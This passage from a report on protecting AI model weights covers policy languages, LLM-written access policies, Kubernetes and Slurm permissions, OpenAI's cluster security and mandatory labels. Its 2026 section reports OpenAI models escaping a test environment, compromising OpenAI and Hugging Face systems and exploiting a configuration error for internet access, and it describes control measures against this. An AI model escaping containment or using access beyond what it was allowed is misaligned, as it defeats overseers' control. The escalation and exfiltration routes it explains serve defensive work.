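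A single grant can be too broad even when no other policy is involved. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data in 2023. They shared a link to download one dataset, but the link's access token gave full control over an entire internal storage account.

### Policies written by language models

Language models could make access decisions themselves or write policies for an engine to apply. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) trained a model to make the decisions, and it was right 98.5% of the time on synthetic requests in a system for homework and grades. An error rate of 1.5% is still too high for controlling access to model weights. A written policy gives the same answer to the same request every time, and people and solvers can check it in advance.

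Human developers often get policies wrong too. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public software projects that use Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. The official checking tools rejected 55.7% of the Cedar policy statements, 52.7% of the Rego policies and 40.6% of the OpenFGA models. Some of these failures are less serious than they look. In one large monitoring project, all four OpenFGA files passed after the researchers added a small configuration file.

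Language models then wrote new policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the existing ones. After automatic repairs, at least 99% passed the checks. Other models wrote test requests from the same material, and the new policies gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. Most OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of those for Cedar and Rego depended on six or more, so the results don't show that OpenFGA is the best language for models. The tests were also imperfect, since human reviewers accepted 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample.

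Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, used Cedar's solver for a stricter test. For each of 375 written requirements, the solver checked whether a policy allowed the requests it had to allow and denied those it had to deny. A policy had to pass every check. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements, but only 33.6% of its policies passed. Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar, and 30.7% of its policies passed.

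In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours and requires approval of the invoice unless the manager is on the corporate network. If a model writes the network exception as a separate permit, the policy is valid and looks reasonable, but it also lets managers on that network make payments at night. A laboratory could make the same mistake with an exception for exports between its own sites.

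Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model on correct policies, after which it passed 42.9% of the time. When they gave it feedback from the solver, describing the failed checks and showing examples of wrongly decided requests, it repaired enough policies to reach 64.0%. Telling it only that it had failed added just 2 percentage points. In a separate test using the rules of one invented organization, a model trained on 1,024 of that organization's cases solved 243 of 256 new ones. The researchers caution that the same process generated the training and test cases, so the model may partly have learned how that process interprets ambiguous requirements.

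*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver while the policy is being written. The system first breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. From these it calculates the minimum and maximum access that the policy may give. A model then writes the policy and revises it until the solver finds no violation. On 200 cases with a known correct answer, this produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The 66% is not comparable with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who used other models and requirements.

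The system completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed their own checks. Nineteen were still wrong because the approved target was wrong. In 16 of these, the target required access that the correct policy denied.

Vatsa and colleagues also warn about mistakes in the schema. If the laboratory recorded "project member" as a job title instead of linking each person to particular projects, a member of any project could read every project's checkpoints. The solver could not detect the mistake, because it would compare every policy with a target based on the same job title. Someone who knows how the projects work has to notice it while reviewing the schema.

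## Kubernetes clusters and OpenAI's research machines

A policy engine can block Maya from downloading the flagship. But researchers mostly use checkpoints through jobs on the training cluster, and the cluster's software controls who can start those jobs. For this, many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014. OpenAI runs its research clusters on it.

### How Kubernetes runs a job

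Kubernetes manages many machines as a single pool. Maya writes a short description of the job she wants to run, listing the program and the number of AI chips and amount of storage it needs, and Kubernetes starts the program on machines that have room. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the software it depends on and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. A large training run can consist of hundreds of pods.

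Anyone who wants to start, inspect or stop something sends a request to the API server, the cluster's central program. The server authenticates the requester and checks the request against the cluster's roles. Admission control then examines the contents of any request that would create or change something.

An administrator can divide the cluster into namespaces, which work somewhat like folders for jobs and settings. The laboratory could create one for each of its 12 projects, such as "project-7". Namespaces separate permissions, but pods from different namespaces can still run on the same machine.

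### Roles, bindings and verbs

A Kubernetes role lists the verbs its holders may use on each type of resource. The laboratory could write this one for Project 7:

```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: project-7
  name: job-runner
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
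  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

People with this role can start and delete jobs in the namespace, view its pods and read their logs. The role has no effect until a binding connects it to a person, a group or a program.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes two kinds of role and two kinds of binding. A Role belongs to one namespace and a ClusterRole to none, which leaves three useful combinations:

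| Role | Binding | Where the permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Role | RoleBinding | In the role's namespace |
| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | Only in the binding's namespace |
| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | In the whole cluster |

With a ClusterRole and separate RoleBindings, the laboratory could define "job-runner" once and use it in all 12 projects. Kubernetes lets person u apply verb v to resource type t in namespace n under this rule:

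allow(u, v, t, n) if there is a binding b with u ∈ holders(b), (v, t) ∈ role(b) and n ∈ scope(b)

A single binding is enough to allow a request, and no rule can deny one. The engineer jorijn points out in *Kubernetes RBAC* that an administrator therefore cannot revoke a particular permission that another binding grants. Suppose the laboratory lets all researchers read logs in the whole cluster and later wants to keep most of them out of Project 7's logs. It can't add an exception for that namespace, so it has to delete the cluster-wide binding and create 11 new ones for the other projects. In Cedar, the laboratory could do the same with a single forbid policy.

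Kubernetes also lacks the NIST standard's sessions and separation-of-duty constraints, and its bindings have no end date. If the laboratory wants Maya's binding to end after six weeks, another program has to delete it.

### Why starting a job can mean reading the weights

The "job-runner" role may let Maya read a checkpoint even though none of its permissions mentions one. Every pod runs under a service account, which is an identity for programs. Suppose Project 7's namespace has a service account called "flagship-reader", and the storage service lets it read the flagship. Anyone who may create jobs in that namespace can choose which of its service accounts a job uses, so they can name "flagship-reader" in the job description and run a program that reads the flagship's weights and writes them somewhere else.

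Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns administrators to look for places where users could gain more privileges than their roles were meant to give them. These are easy to overlook. Kubernetes (2017) published a sample role, "deployer", that lets its holders take any action on deployments but only view pods. A deployment is an instruction to keep a certain number of pods running, so holders of the role can still start pods by creating one. The role also gives full access to secrets, where clusters keep passwords and keys, and one of those might give direct access to the storage.

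Entering a running pod has much the same effect. A separate Kubernetes permission, "pods/exec", lets someone run commands inside a pod. Researchers use it to find out why a job has stalled. The commands can access the pod's files and run under its identity. If Maya's job has copied the flagship to its disk, a colleague with this permission could copy it from there without any storage permission. The storage log would show only that Maya's job had read the checkpoint.

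Some permissions are dangerous because they lead to others. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* lists among the common risks the verbs "bind" and "escalate", which lift the normal restriction against granting permissions you don't have yourself. The list also includes the right to create persistent volumes, the cluster's units of storage, because a volume can point to a machine's own disk, where other projects' jobs may have left checkpoints. Impersonation lets an administrator test a rule by sending a request in someone else's name, but anyone with that permission could also use it to act as Maya.

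The laboratory could give each project its own service accounts and let only people approved to read the flagship's weights create jobs in Project 7's namespace. This is simple and fairly safe, but it fails as soon as the project adds someone who should be able to run jobs but not read the weights.

### What an admission policy can check

*Kubernetes RBAC privilege escalation mitigation*, a blog post by seifrajhi, explains that roles determine who may create a pod but not what the pod contains. Without further checks, a user could start a program with full administrative rights over its container, and perhaps break out of it into the machine. An admission policy can examine the whole job description, so the laboratory could use one to refuse any job that asks for such rights, mounts the machine's own disk or uses an unapproved container image. It could write the policies in Rego or in Kubernetes'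 built-in format.

A policy can also link the requester to the contents of the request. For person u and job j, the laboratory could use this rule:

allow create(u, j) if account(j) ≠ flagship-reader or u ∈ flagship-approved

Everyone with the "job-runner" role can then start ordinary jobs, but only people in the "flagship-approved" group can start one that reads the flagship. A role alone could not set this limit, because a role covers all jobs in the namespace.

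The policy has to check the job rather than the pods. After Maya submits a job, a component of Kubernetes creates the pods on her behalf, so the requests to create them list that component as the requester instead of Maya. The laboratory needs the same rule for deployments and every other kind of workload. It must apply the rule to changes too, or someone could create a harmless deployment and switch its service account later.

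Admission control never examines read requests to the API server, so it cannot stop a person whose role allows it from reading logs or secrets. It can refuse an attempt to open a session in a pod, but it cannot inspect the commands that follow.

### Maya's job from submission to checkpoint

In week 3 of her project, Maya wants to train a small model that detects certain concepts in the flagship's internal signals. Her job has to load the flagship first. She belongs to "flagship-approved" and has the "job-runner" role, so the request proceeds like this:

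1. Maya submits a job description that names "flagship-reader" as the service account. The API server finds a binding that lets her create jobs in Project 7.
2. The admission policy confirms that she may use this account and that the job asks for no special rights over the machine.
3. Kubernetes starts the pods and gives them a short-lived token signed by the cluster. The cloud service verifies the signature and exchanges the token for storage credentials.
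4. The program requests the flagship. The storage service checks whether "flagship-reader" may read it, and sends the weights.

| Decision | What it checks | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster role | Whether Maya may create jobs here | What the job contains |
| Admission policy | Whether she may use this account, and the job's settings | What the program does later |
| Workload identity | Whether the pod really has this account | Who submitted the job |
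| Storage permission | Whether this account may read the flagship | Who submitted the job, or where the data goes |

Of the four decisions, only the storage permission refers to the checkpoint, and if the storage service refuses, the job can't read the weights. But the storage permission relies on the other three decisions to keep unauthorized people away from "flagship-reader". If the laboratory forgot the admission policy, Jonas could submit the same job as Maya and the storage service would treat both jobs alike. If an engineer let every service account in the cluster read the flagship, the admission policy would still work as written but would no longer protect the weights, since Jonas could use another account.

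An auditor who wants to know who can read the flagship therefore has to include more people than the storage settings list:

readers(flagship) = people with storage permission ∪ people who can run code as an account that has it

The second group includes administrators of the machines and people who can enter the pods. To find out who was responsible for a particular read, the auditor has to match the storage log, which shows the name "flagship-reader", with the cluster's log of who created which job.

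When the project lead removes Maya after six weeks, the API server and the admission policy reject any new jobs she submits. A job she started the day before keeps running, because Kubernetes does not check roles again after creating the pods. The laboratory also has to delete her pods and look for checkpoint files on the project's shared disks.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on June 5, 2024, describes the machines the company used to train its most advanced models. It identifies unreleased weights as the most important asset to protect. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They used Entra ID to manage identities and Kubernetes to manage jobs.

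The design includes all four decisions in Maya's case. Kubernetes roles limited what each job and user could do. Admission policies set a minimum standard for every job, including its privileges and network access. Azure authenticated and authorized access to the storage accounts that held the weights, and OpenAI connected those accounts to its clusters through private links to reduce the storage's exposure to the internet.

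OpenAI also controlled where the data could go afterwards. Kubernetes roles don't govern network traffic. As jorijn notes, a compromised pod with no role permissions can still reach every service in the cluster unless an administrator restricts the network. OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and used private links to keep that list short. If Maya's program tried to send the flagship to an unlisted server, the network would drop the connection.

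A single permissive entry can weaken an entire allowlist. If the laboratory allowed a public file-hosting site because researchers download datasets from it, Maya's program might be able to upload the flagship to her own account there, since a rule based only on the site's address applies equally to her account and the laboratory's.

For some riskier tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, software that adds another barrier between a container and its machine. Ordinary containers share the machine's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape from its container.

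An engineer who can edit a cluster's roles can grant any access, so OpenAI also had safeguards for changes to the cluster. It kept the infrastructure's configuration as code and required several people to approve changes before they took effect. An automated system enforced the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. If that configuration includes roles, the system would soon undo a manual edit to a role.

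An outside security company and OpenAI's own staff tested the research environment by attacking it, but OpenAI did not publish the results and withheld the details of how it detects theft. The description therefore shows a sensible design but not how well the company carried it out. In November 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that staff had complained about lax controls since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

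### AccessManager

OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle employees' requests for access. For a researcher like Maya, it would work roughly as follows:

1. She searches for the resource she needs, such as the storage that holds the flagship.
2. GPT-4 suggests roles that would give her access to it, and she requests one.
3. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers that the policy for this resource names. Storage with model weights requires approval from more than one person.
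4. If they agree, she gets the role for a limited period. Unless someone renews it, she then loses the access automatically.

Because the role expires by default, forgetting about it interrupts Maya's work instead of leaving her with access to the flagship. Sending requests to different approvers also helps because people close to a project are more likely than a central administrator to know whether Maya needs the checkpoint.

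OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles so that employees would rely less on broad ones. The model could not grant access, and both the employee and the approvers could notice a bad suggestion. Still, an approver may assume that the suggested role is correct. OpenAI gave no figures on how often the suggestions were correct or whether employees ended up with fewer permissions.

AccessManager approves people, but jobs do most of the reading, and OpenAI does not explain how a person's approval carried over to the service accounts their jobs used. If a service account in the example laboratory already had access to the flagship, Jonas could skip the approval procedure by starting a job under that account. The laboratory could prevent this by automatically adding people to "flagship-approved" when they are approved and removing them when the approval expires, so that the admission policy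 always uses the current list.

### Changes to research access in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

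OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the July incident had made the safeguards more urgent but that they were not a direct reaction to it. Some measures clearly were a reaction, since OpenAI writes that right after the incident it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined these workloads one by one before letting them resume.

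OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time rather than only for a task. AccessManager already put an expiry date on access to sensitive resources in 2024, but some standing privileges evidently remained two years later. They may have covered resources that OpenAI had considered less sensitive, or belonged to programs that never went through AccessManager. OpenAI has not said which ones it removed.

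It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Suppose the example laboratory had one service that fetched checkpoints for every project. The service would need permission to read all of them, so an attacker who took control of it from a minor project could get the flagship project's checkpoints too. With a separate service for each project, the attacker would get only the minor project's checkpoints.

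Stronger isolation became mandatory for any workload that runs code written by a model. This matters for access to weights because Kubernetes cannot distinguish Maya's code from a model's code within one pod. If her job loads the flagship and lets the model run programs in the same pod, those programs can use "flagship-reader" to read the checkpoint. She could instead put the model in one pod and run its programs in another that has no service account token and no route to the storage. OpenAI similarly designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

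OpenAI reports that these changes were very costly and delayed its research. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

OpenAI's August procedure for stopping suspicious activity would have been too slow to prevent a theft of the flagship model, which takes 27 minutes to download at the laboratory's connection speed. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the activity.

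The 2024 design allowed access to some listed internet destinations, but on October 23 Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI was ending internet access during training. The company gave a fuller account on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in isolated environments without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from them. If a model does reach the internet, the system pauses the work automatically.

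These barriers can fail too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. Removing a Kubernetes role doesn't stop jobs that are already running, and Control Room partly makes up for this by stopping model output. But a job that only copies checkpoint files doesn't run a model, so the laboratory would need another way to stop it. Most of the November measures restrict models more than they restrict employees, and a researcher with permission to read the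 weights would keep that permission.

### Exceptions for research

OpenAI argued in 2024 that research sometimes needs exceptions to security rules, with other controls to compensate for them. Researchers often can't predict what the next experiment will require. For example, a new debugging tool might need special rights over the machine, and the admission policy would block it. Without exceptions, Maya might wait weeks for the security team to support her tool, or the team might weaken the policy for everyone to avoid such requests, which is less safe than allowing an exception for one job.

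An exception may stay in place after the project that needed it ends. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of programs and AI agents, warns that exceptions accumulate faster than reviews can remove them in Kubernetes clusters that mix old applications, shared service accounts and manual approvals. It offers no measurements. The example laboratory starts 48 projects a year. If each needed one exception and one in ten exceptions outlived its project, about five would be left over every year, and each could expose weights without serving any current project.

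Leftover exceptions are hard to notice in Kubernetes because a forgotten role binding causes no error and no later rule overrides it. Administrators can also relax the standard pod restrictions for an entire namespace by changing its label, which is convenient when a tool fails at night. The exemption then covers every future job in the namespace, including jobs run by people who don't know about it.

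OpenAI's case for exceptions is reasonable, but only if they are at least as temporary as ordinary access. Its 2024 description mentions an expiry date for access to sensitive resources but not for exceptions to the security baseline. OpenAI could assign each exception one job, one owner and an end date, and require someone other than the owner to approve any renewal. It could also count how often people request the same exception. If every interpretability project needs the same debugging tool, the security team should build a safe way to run it.

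## Slurm clusters and the Isambard-AI supercomputer

Most research supercomputers use Slurm, an open-source job scheduler, instead of Kubernetes. A researcher submits a job as a script that specifies how many machines or AI chips it needs and for how long. The job waits in a queue until they are free. Slurm then runs it as the researcher's Unix user, the identity that Linux and similar operating systems check before opening a file. Slurm controls only the use of the machines, so file permissions determine whether the job can read a checkpoint.

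### Who may run a job

An account in Slurm is a budget of computing time, not a login. The example laboratory could give each of its 12 projects its own account. An association links a user to an account on a particular cluster, and an administrator can restrict the association to one partition, a named set of machines with its own rules. Quality of service (QOS) classes set priorities and limits. The laboratory might have one for urgent jobs that use at most 64 chips.

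With all these checks turned on, the rule for user u, account a, partition q and service class s is roughly:

allow run(u, a, q, s) if an association links u to a, covers q and includes s, and q accepts a, s and at least one of u's groups

This rule doesn't refer to any files. *Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer, SchedMD, describes limits on things like jobs, machines, processors and minutes. Slurm can therefore reserve 64 chips for Maya without information about which checkpoint she will load.

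Some of the checks are off by default. Slurm does not require an association until an administrator turns on enforcement, and a new partition accepts every account and group. Users can also get around some limits. If an administrator limits users to one chip of a certain type, someone who asks for two chips without naming a type can still get two of that type. SchedMD suggests a small script that rejects requests that don't name a type.

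A project lead can act as coordinator of the project's account. According to SchedMD's *User Permissions*, coordinators can add users, cancel jobs and change limits, but cannot raise a limit above the parent account's. Operators can edit any record in Slurm's database. Administrators can also change anything in the program that controls the cluster.

Slurm users can see one another's jobs unless an administrator hides them with the PrivateData setting, according to the Slurm manual published by Debian. If Maya names her job "flagship-probe", anyone on the cluster could learn that she works with the flagship and might be worth targeting.

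### Why Maya's job cannot open the flagship

Suppose the laboratory keeps the flagship on storage that every machine in the cluster can reach, with these permissions:

```
drwxr-s---  engineer  release  /projects/release
-rw-r-----  engineer  release  /projects/release/flagship
```

The first line describes the directory and the second describes the file. Each line gives the permissions, the owner and the group. The nine permission characters after the first form three sets of three, for the owner, the group and everyone else. The letters r, w and x stand for read, write and execute, and on a directory x lets a user reach the files inside. The s combines x with a rule that new files inherit the directory's group. The engineer can therefore change the flagship, members of "release" can read it, and nobody else has access.

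Maya belongs to the group "project-7" but not to "release". Slurm finds her association, waits for eight free chips and starts the job. When her program tries to open the flagship, the operating system refuses with the message "Permission denied". Slurm does not check whether a job can open the files it needs before starting it, so Maya's job may have waited all night before failing.

The engineer could help her in three ways:

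| Change | Who can then read the weights | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add Maya to "release" | Maya and the existing group | She can also read that group's other files |
| Copy the flagship to Project 7's shared directory | The existing group and everyone on Project 7 | There are now two copies to protect |
| Add Maya to the flagship's access list | Maya and the existing group | The entry has no end date |

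Copying the file into the shared directory is probably the most tempting option, since project members already use that directory for data. Suppose Project 7 has five members, two of whom only prepare charts. New files inherit the directory's group, and common default settings let the group read them, so all five members can read the flagship weights. Cenaero, a Belgian research centre, uses this inheritance to count files against the right project's storage quota. An administrator might set it up for that purpose without thinking about access to weights.

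Moving the file within the same storage system would normally leave it in the group "release". It would then appear in the shared directory, but neither Maya nor her colleagues could open it.

An access list adds named users or groups to the three basic sets. On many Linux systems, the engineer would need two commands:

```
setfacl -m u:maya:x /projects/release
setfacl -m u:maya:r /projects/release/flagship
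```

The first lets Maya pass through the directory without listing its contents, and the second lets her read the flagship. This is the closest of the three to least privilege. It takes more work if the checkpoint consists of thousands of files. NeSI, a research computing service in New Zealand, warns in *File Permissions and Groups* that changing access lists on many files at once can strain its backup system, and advises making such changes early in a project.

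After six weeks, the project lead deletes Maya's association, and Slurm immediately cancels her running and waiting jobs under it. But she remains on the access list, so she could still connect to a login node, where researchers prepare their jobs, and copy the flagship model from there. The laboratory has to remove her from the access list as well.

If Maya is removed only from a Unix group, she may still be able to submit jobs to a partition restricted to that group, even if those jobs can no longer read the group's files. Slurm keeps its own list of the users whose groups may use a partition, and updates it only when an administrator restarts or reconfigures Slurm or resets the partition's group setting.

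Unix permissions also let a file's owner decide who can read it. If Maya saves her own copy of the flagship model, she can make it readable to every user with one command. Preventing this requires labels that the operating system enforces.

### Logins to compute nodes and the power of root

Researchers sometimes need to log in to a compute node, a machine that runs jobs, to find out why a program has stalled. If logins were unrestricted, they could also use its chips without waiting in the queue. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that refuses a login unless the user has a job running on that machine. The module attaches the session to the job, so that Slurm can end both together and the job's limits apply to everything the user starts.

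If Maya and Jonas both have jobs on the same machine, both can log in to it. File permissions then have to protect any part of the flagship that Maya's job has stored on the local disk.

The module always admits root, the user with full control of a Unix machine, before it reads Slurm's configuration. Administrators can also exempt their personal accounts. These exemptions are necessary because someone must be able to log in and repair a machine that no longer runs jobs.

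It also lets these administrators bypass most of the limits described so far. On a local disk, root can read any file whatever its permissions. Shared storage can refuse requests from root, but it often relies on each machine to identify the user making the request, so root could switch to Maya's identity and read the flagship as her. Root can also read the memory of a running job. An auditor therefore has to assume that anyone with root access to a machine that mounts the storage could read the weights.

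### Logging in to Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips and runs its jobs with Slurm. It serves academic researchers and the government's AI Safety Institute. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the supercomputer's operators, describes its access system.

If Maya worked at a university and joined a project there, she would get access in these steps:

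1. The operators create the project with a time limit and a budget of computing time. Its lead invites Maya, who as an ordinary researcher cannot invite anyone else.
2. She logs in with her university account through MyAccessID, a service that connects universities' login systems. The portal checks whether she has an invitation. Without one her registration fails, even though her university has confirmed who she is.
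3. A program on her laptop requests a certificate for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Unix machine. The certificate lists her Unix users for all her active projects.
4. She connects through a relay to a login node and submits her job to Slurm.

Many companies remove a departing employee's access by hand. Because Maya logs in to Isambard-AI through the university, she can no longer request a new certificate if she leaves and the university closes her account. People from organizations outside the federation, including the AI Safety Institute, use accounts managed by the operators in Bristol, who may have to notice when one of these users changes jobs.

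Isambard-AI gives each person a separate Unix user for each project. On an ordinary Unix system, Maya would have the permissions of all her groups and could copy a checkpoint from one project's directory to another's with a single command. On Isambard-AI, her session for Project 7 has only that project's permissions, much like a session in the NIST RBAC model with one active role. She can still open two sessions and copy a file between them through her laptop, but she is less likely to mix the projects by accident.

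Isambard-AI's SSH certificates last 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, a guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. An SSH connection can outlast the certificate that opened it, so BriCS forbids sessions that continue after the user disconnects, and its staff may end them without warning. The ban on getting around the time limit explicitly covers AI agents. BriCS tells users to submit long tasks as Slurm jobs, which can keep running after the certificate expires.

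Twelve hours is still far longer than the 27 minutes it takes to download the flagship. For emergencies, Alam and colleagues built a kill switch that can immediately disconnect a flagged user or shut down the relay for everyone. People outside the Isambard team can also operate it, so a response doesn't have to wait for the team.

### Where a checkpoint would be safest on Isambard-AI

BriCS's *Storage spaces* lists the default permissions for each directory as numbers. The last three digits are for the owner, the group and everyone else, in that order. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted: 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. A leading 2 means new files inherit the directory's group.

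| Directory | Permissions | Group | Who can list its files by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0750 | Project | The owner and the project's members |
| Scratch | 0750 | The user's own | The owner |
| Project | 2770 | Project | The project's members |
| Public | 2775 | Project | Every user of the system |

The permissions on individual files can be stricter. The best place for Maya to keep the flagship model is her scratch directory, which BriCS already recommends for job checkpoints. Her colleagues might be able to read it if she kept it in her home directory. If she put a checkpoint with ordinary file permissions in the public directory, which exists to share files with other projects, every user of the supercomputer could read it.

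Any project member can also delete a checkpoint stored directly in the project directory, even one they cannot read, because Unix treats deleting a file as a change to its directory. BriCS does not back up this storage. When the project ends, BriCS blocks access to the storage and deletes the remaining data. This prevents old projects from leaving checkpoints behind, but researchers who forget the end date can lose their checkpoints.

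### NIST's zones and controls

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, follows NIST's 2024 security architecture for high-performance computing. *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) lists the architecture's four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Isambard-AI users can reach the computing zone only with credentials from the access zone. Only administrators can enter the management zone, and they hold their roles for a limited time.

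Alam and colleagues expected about 20 administrators, who have separate accounts with hardware keys and reach the machines through a separate network. Each service has its own list of administrators, so nobody automatically controls every service. This reduces the number of people with root access to any one machine, but not what root can read there. The paper describes the design only months after the first machines arrived, when an independent security assessment was still to come.

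NIST added more detailed guidance in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a general set of security controls, and adapts 60 controls to high-performance computing, partly to safeguard AI models. The baseline requires least privilege, separation of duties and regular reviews of people's privileges, so a laboratory that follows it would have to check whether Maya still needs her access.

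The guidance is meant to preserve performance, which explains some of the gaps on supercomputers. Isambard-AI runs jobs directly on the hardware because virtual machines, a common way to separate users, do not suit jobs that span thousands of chips. Alam and colleagues also note that encryption is not yet widespread in the fast networks and file systems of such machines. A laboratory could therefore struggle to meet the European code's encryption measures on many supercomputers.

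### A flaw in Slurm's own permissions

On September 2, 2026, SchedMD fixed a flaw in Slurm's database permissions in three versions of the software (Wickberg, 2026, *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9*). Operators may edit almost everything in the database, but the flaw also let them alter the accounts of Administrators, who rank above them. SchedMD had told its paying customers two weeks earlier and offered them patches.

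Wickberg (2025) reported in *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11* that a similar mistake allowed a coordinator to promote a user to Administrator. This flaw was probably more dangerous for a laboratory, because a laboratory might make every project lead a coordinator. An Administrator's powers cover jobs, partitions and limits, so neither flaw would by itself have given access to the flagship model's weights.

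Installing a fix can take a while. Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* lists a corrected package for Debian 13 but still marks the Debian 12 package as vulnerable. A laboratory could reduce the number of operators until it can update.

### Slurm compared with Kubernetes

| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Files a job can reach | Everything its user may read on the shared storage | What the job description mounts, and what its service account may read |
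| Identity of the job | The person who submitted it | A service account |
| Who sees other people's jobs | Everyone, by default | People whose role allows it |
| After someone loses permission to run jobs | Slurm cancels the jobs when an administrator deletes the association | Running jobs continue |

Kubernetes isolates jobs better than Slurm by default, because a typical Slurm job runs without a container and can access the same storage as its user can on the login node. But if Jonas submits Maya's script to Slurm, the job runs as Jonas and cannot read files that only Maya may open. Kubernetes needs an admission policy to enforce the same restriction.

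By default, Slurm relies on a program called MUNGE to identify users. The cluster's machines share a secret key, which MUNGE uses to issue short-lived credentials that identify the user. Anyone who obtained the key could pose as another user. In February 2026, MUNGE's developers disclosed a flaw that could expose the key, and SchedMD told sites to treat the flaw as seriously as an attack that gives an ordinary user root access. Slurm's newer built-in authentication was not affected, but a site cannot safely switch to it while jobs are running.

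Slurm makes it easier to link a job to a person but may record little about what the job did. It keeps no accounting records until an administrator sets up the database. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* describes options to save job scripts, log submissions and count the data each job exchanges with Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers. These counts are accurate only if no other job is using the same machines. They could show that Maya's job read 2 terabytes, but the laboratory would need a log from the storage system to show that the data came from the flagship. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the database can also list past changes to accounts and users, which would help an auditor find out who added Maya to a project.

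Some organizations use both Kubernetes and Slurm. Isambard-AI runs its login services on a Kubernetes cluster in a public cloud and uses Slurm to run the supercomputer itself. An intruder who breaks into a web service on the cloud cluster has not yet reached the machines that hold the data, though it would be serious if the intruder gained the ability to issue credentials.

The cloud company CoreWeave instead runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes in its SUNK product. CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt* warns that since version 8.0, compute nodes accept SSH logins by default and customers must set up the login restriction themselves. Until they do, any user with a registered key can log in to any compute node and start programs outside Slurm's control. Even with the restriction in place, a Kubernetes user with permission to run commands inside the pods that act as compute nodes could bypass it, because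 the pam_slurm_adopt module normally checks only SSH logins. A laboratory with this setup should give that permission only to administrators it already trusts with root.

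## Mandatory labels, data-flow limits and the SL5 draft standard

Suppose Maya can read the flagship checkpoint and write to "team-share", a bucket that all 60 employees can read. Each permission makes sense by itself, but together they let her, or a malicious program running in her session, copy the checkpoint into that bucket. Most access systems would allow this because they decide each request separately. NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft, therefore distinguishes information-flow control, which regulates where information can travel, from rules about who may access it.

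### No reading up and no writing down

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation developed rules for US Air Force computers that held files at different classification levels. Their model is the classic form of mandatory access control, in which a file's owner cannot waive the rules.

Every file and every session has a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. The example laboratory can keep its levels of 1 (internal), 2 (restricted) and 3 (critical), and make each project a compartment. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

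(ℓ₁, C₁) ≥ (ℓ₂, C₂) if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and C₂ ⊆ C₁

Two rules then apply to a session s and a file or bucket f:

- **No reading up:** s may read f only if label(s) ≥ label(f).
- **No writing down:** s may write to f only if label(f) ≥ label(s).

Ordinary permissions still apply, so labels can only restrict access further. The laboratory's attribute rule already prevented reading up by comparing Maya's clearance and projects with the checkpoint's tags, but it did not prevent writing down.

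Maya's session has the label (2, {P7}), where P7 stands for Project 7, and so does the flagship. The system makes these checks for two buckets:

| Bucket | Label | Can she read it? | Can she write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
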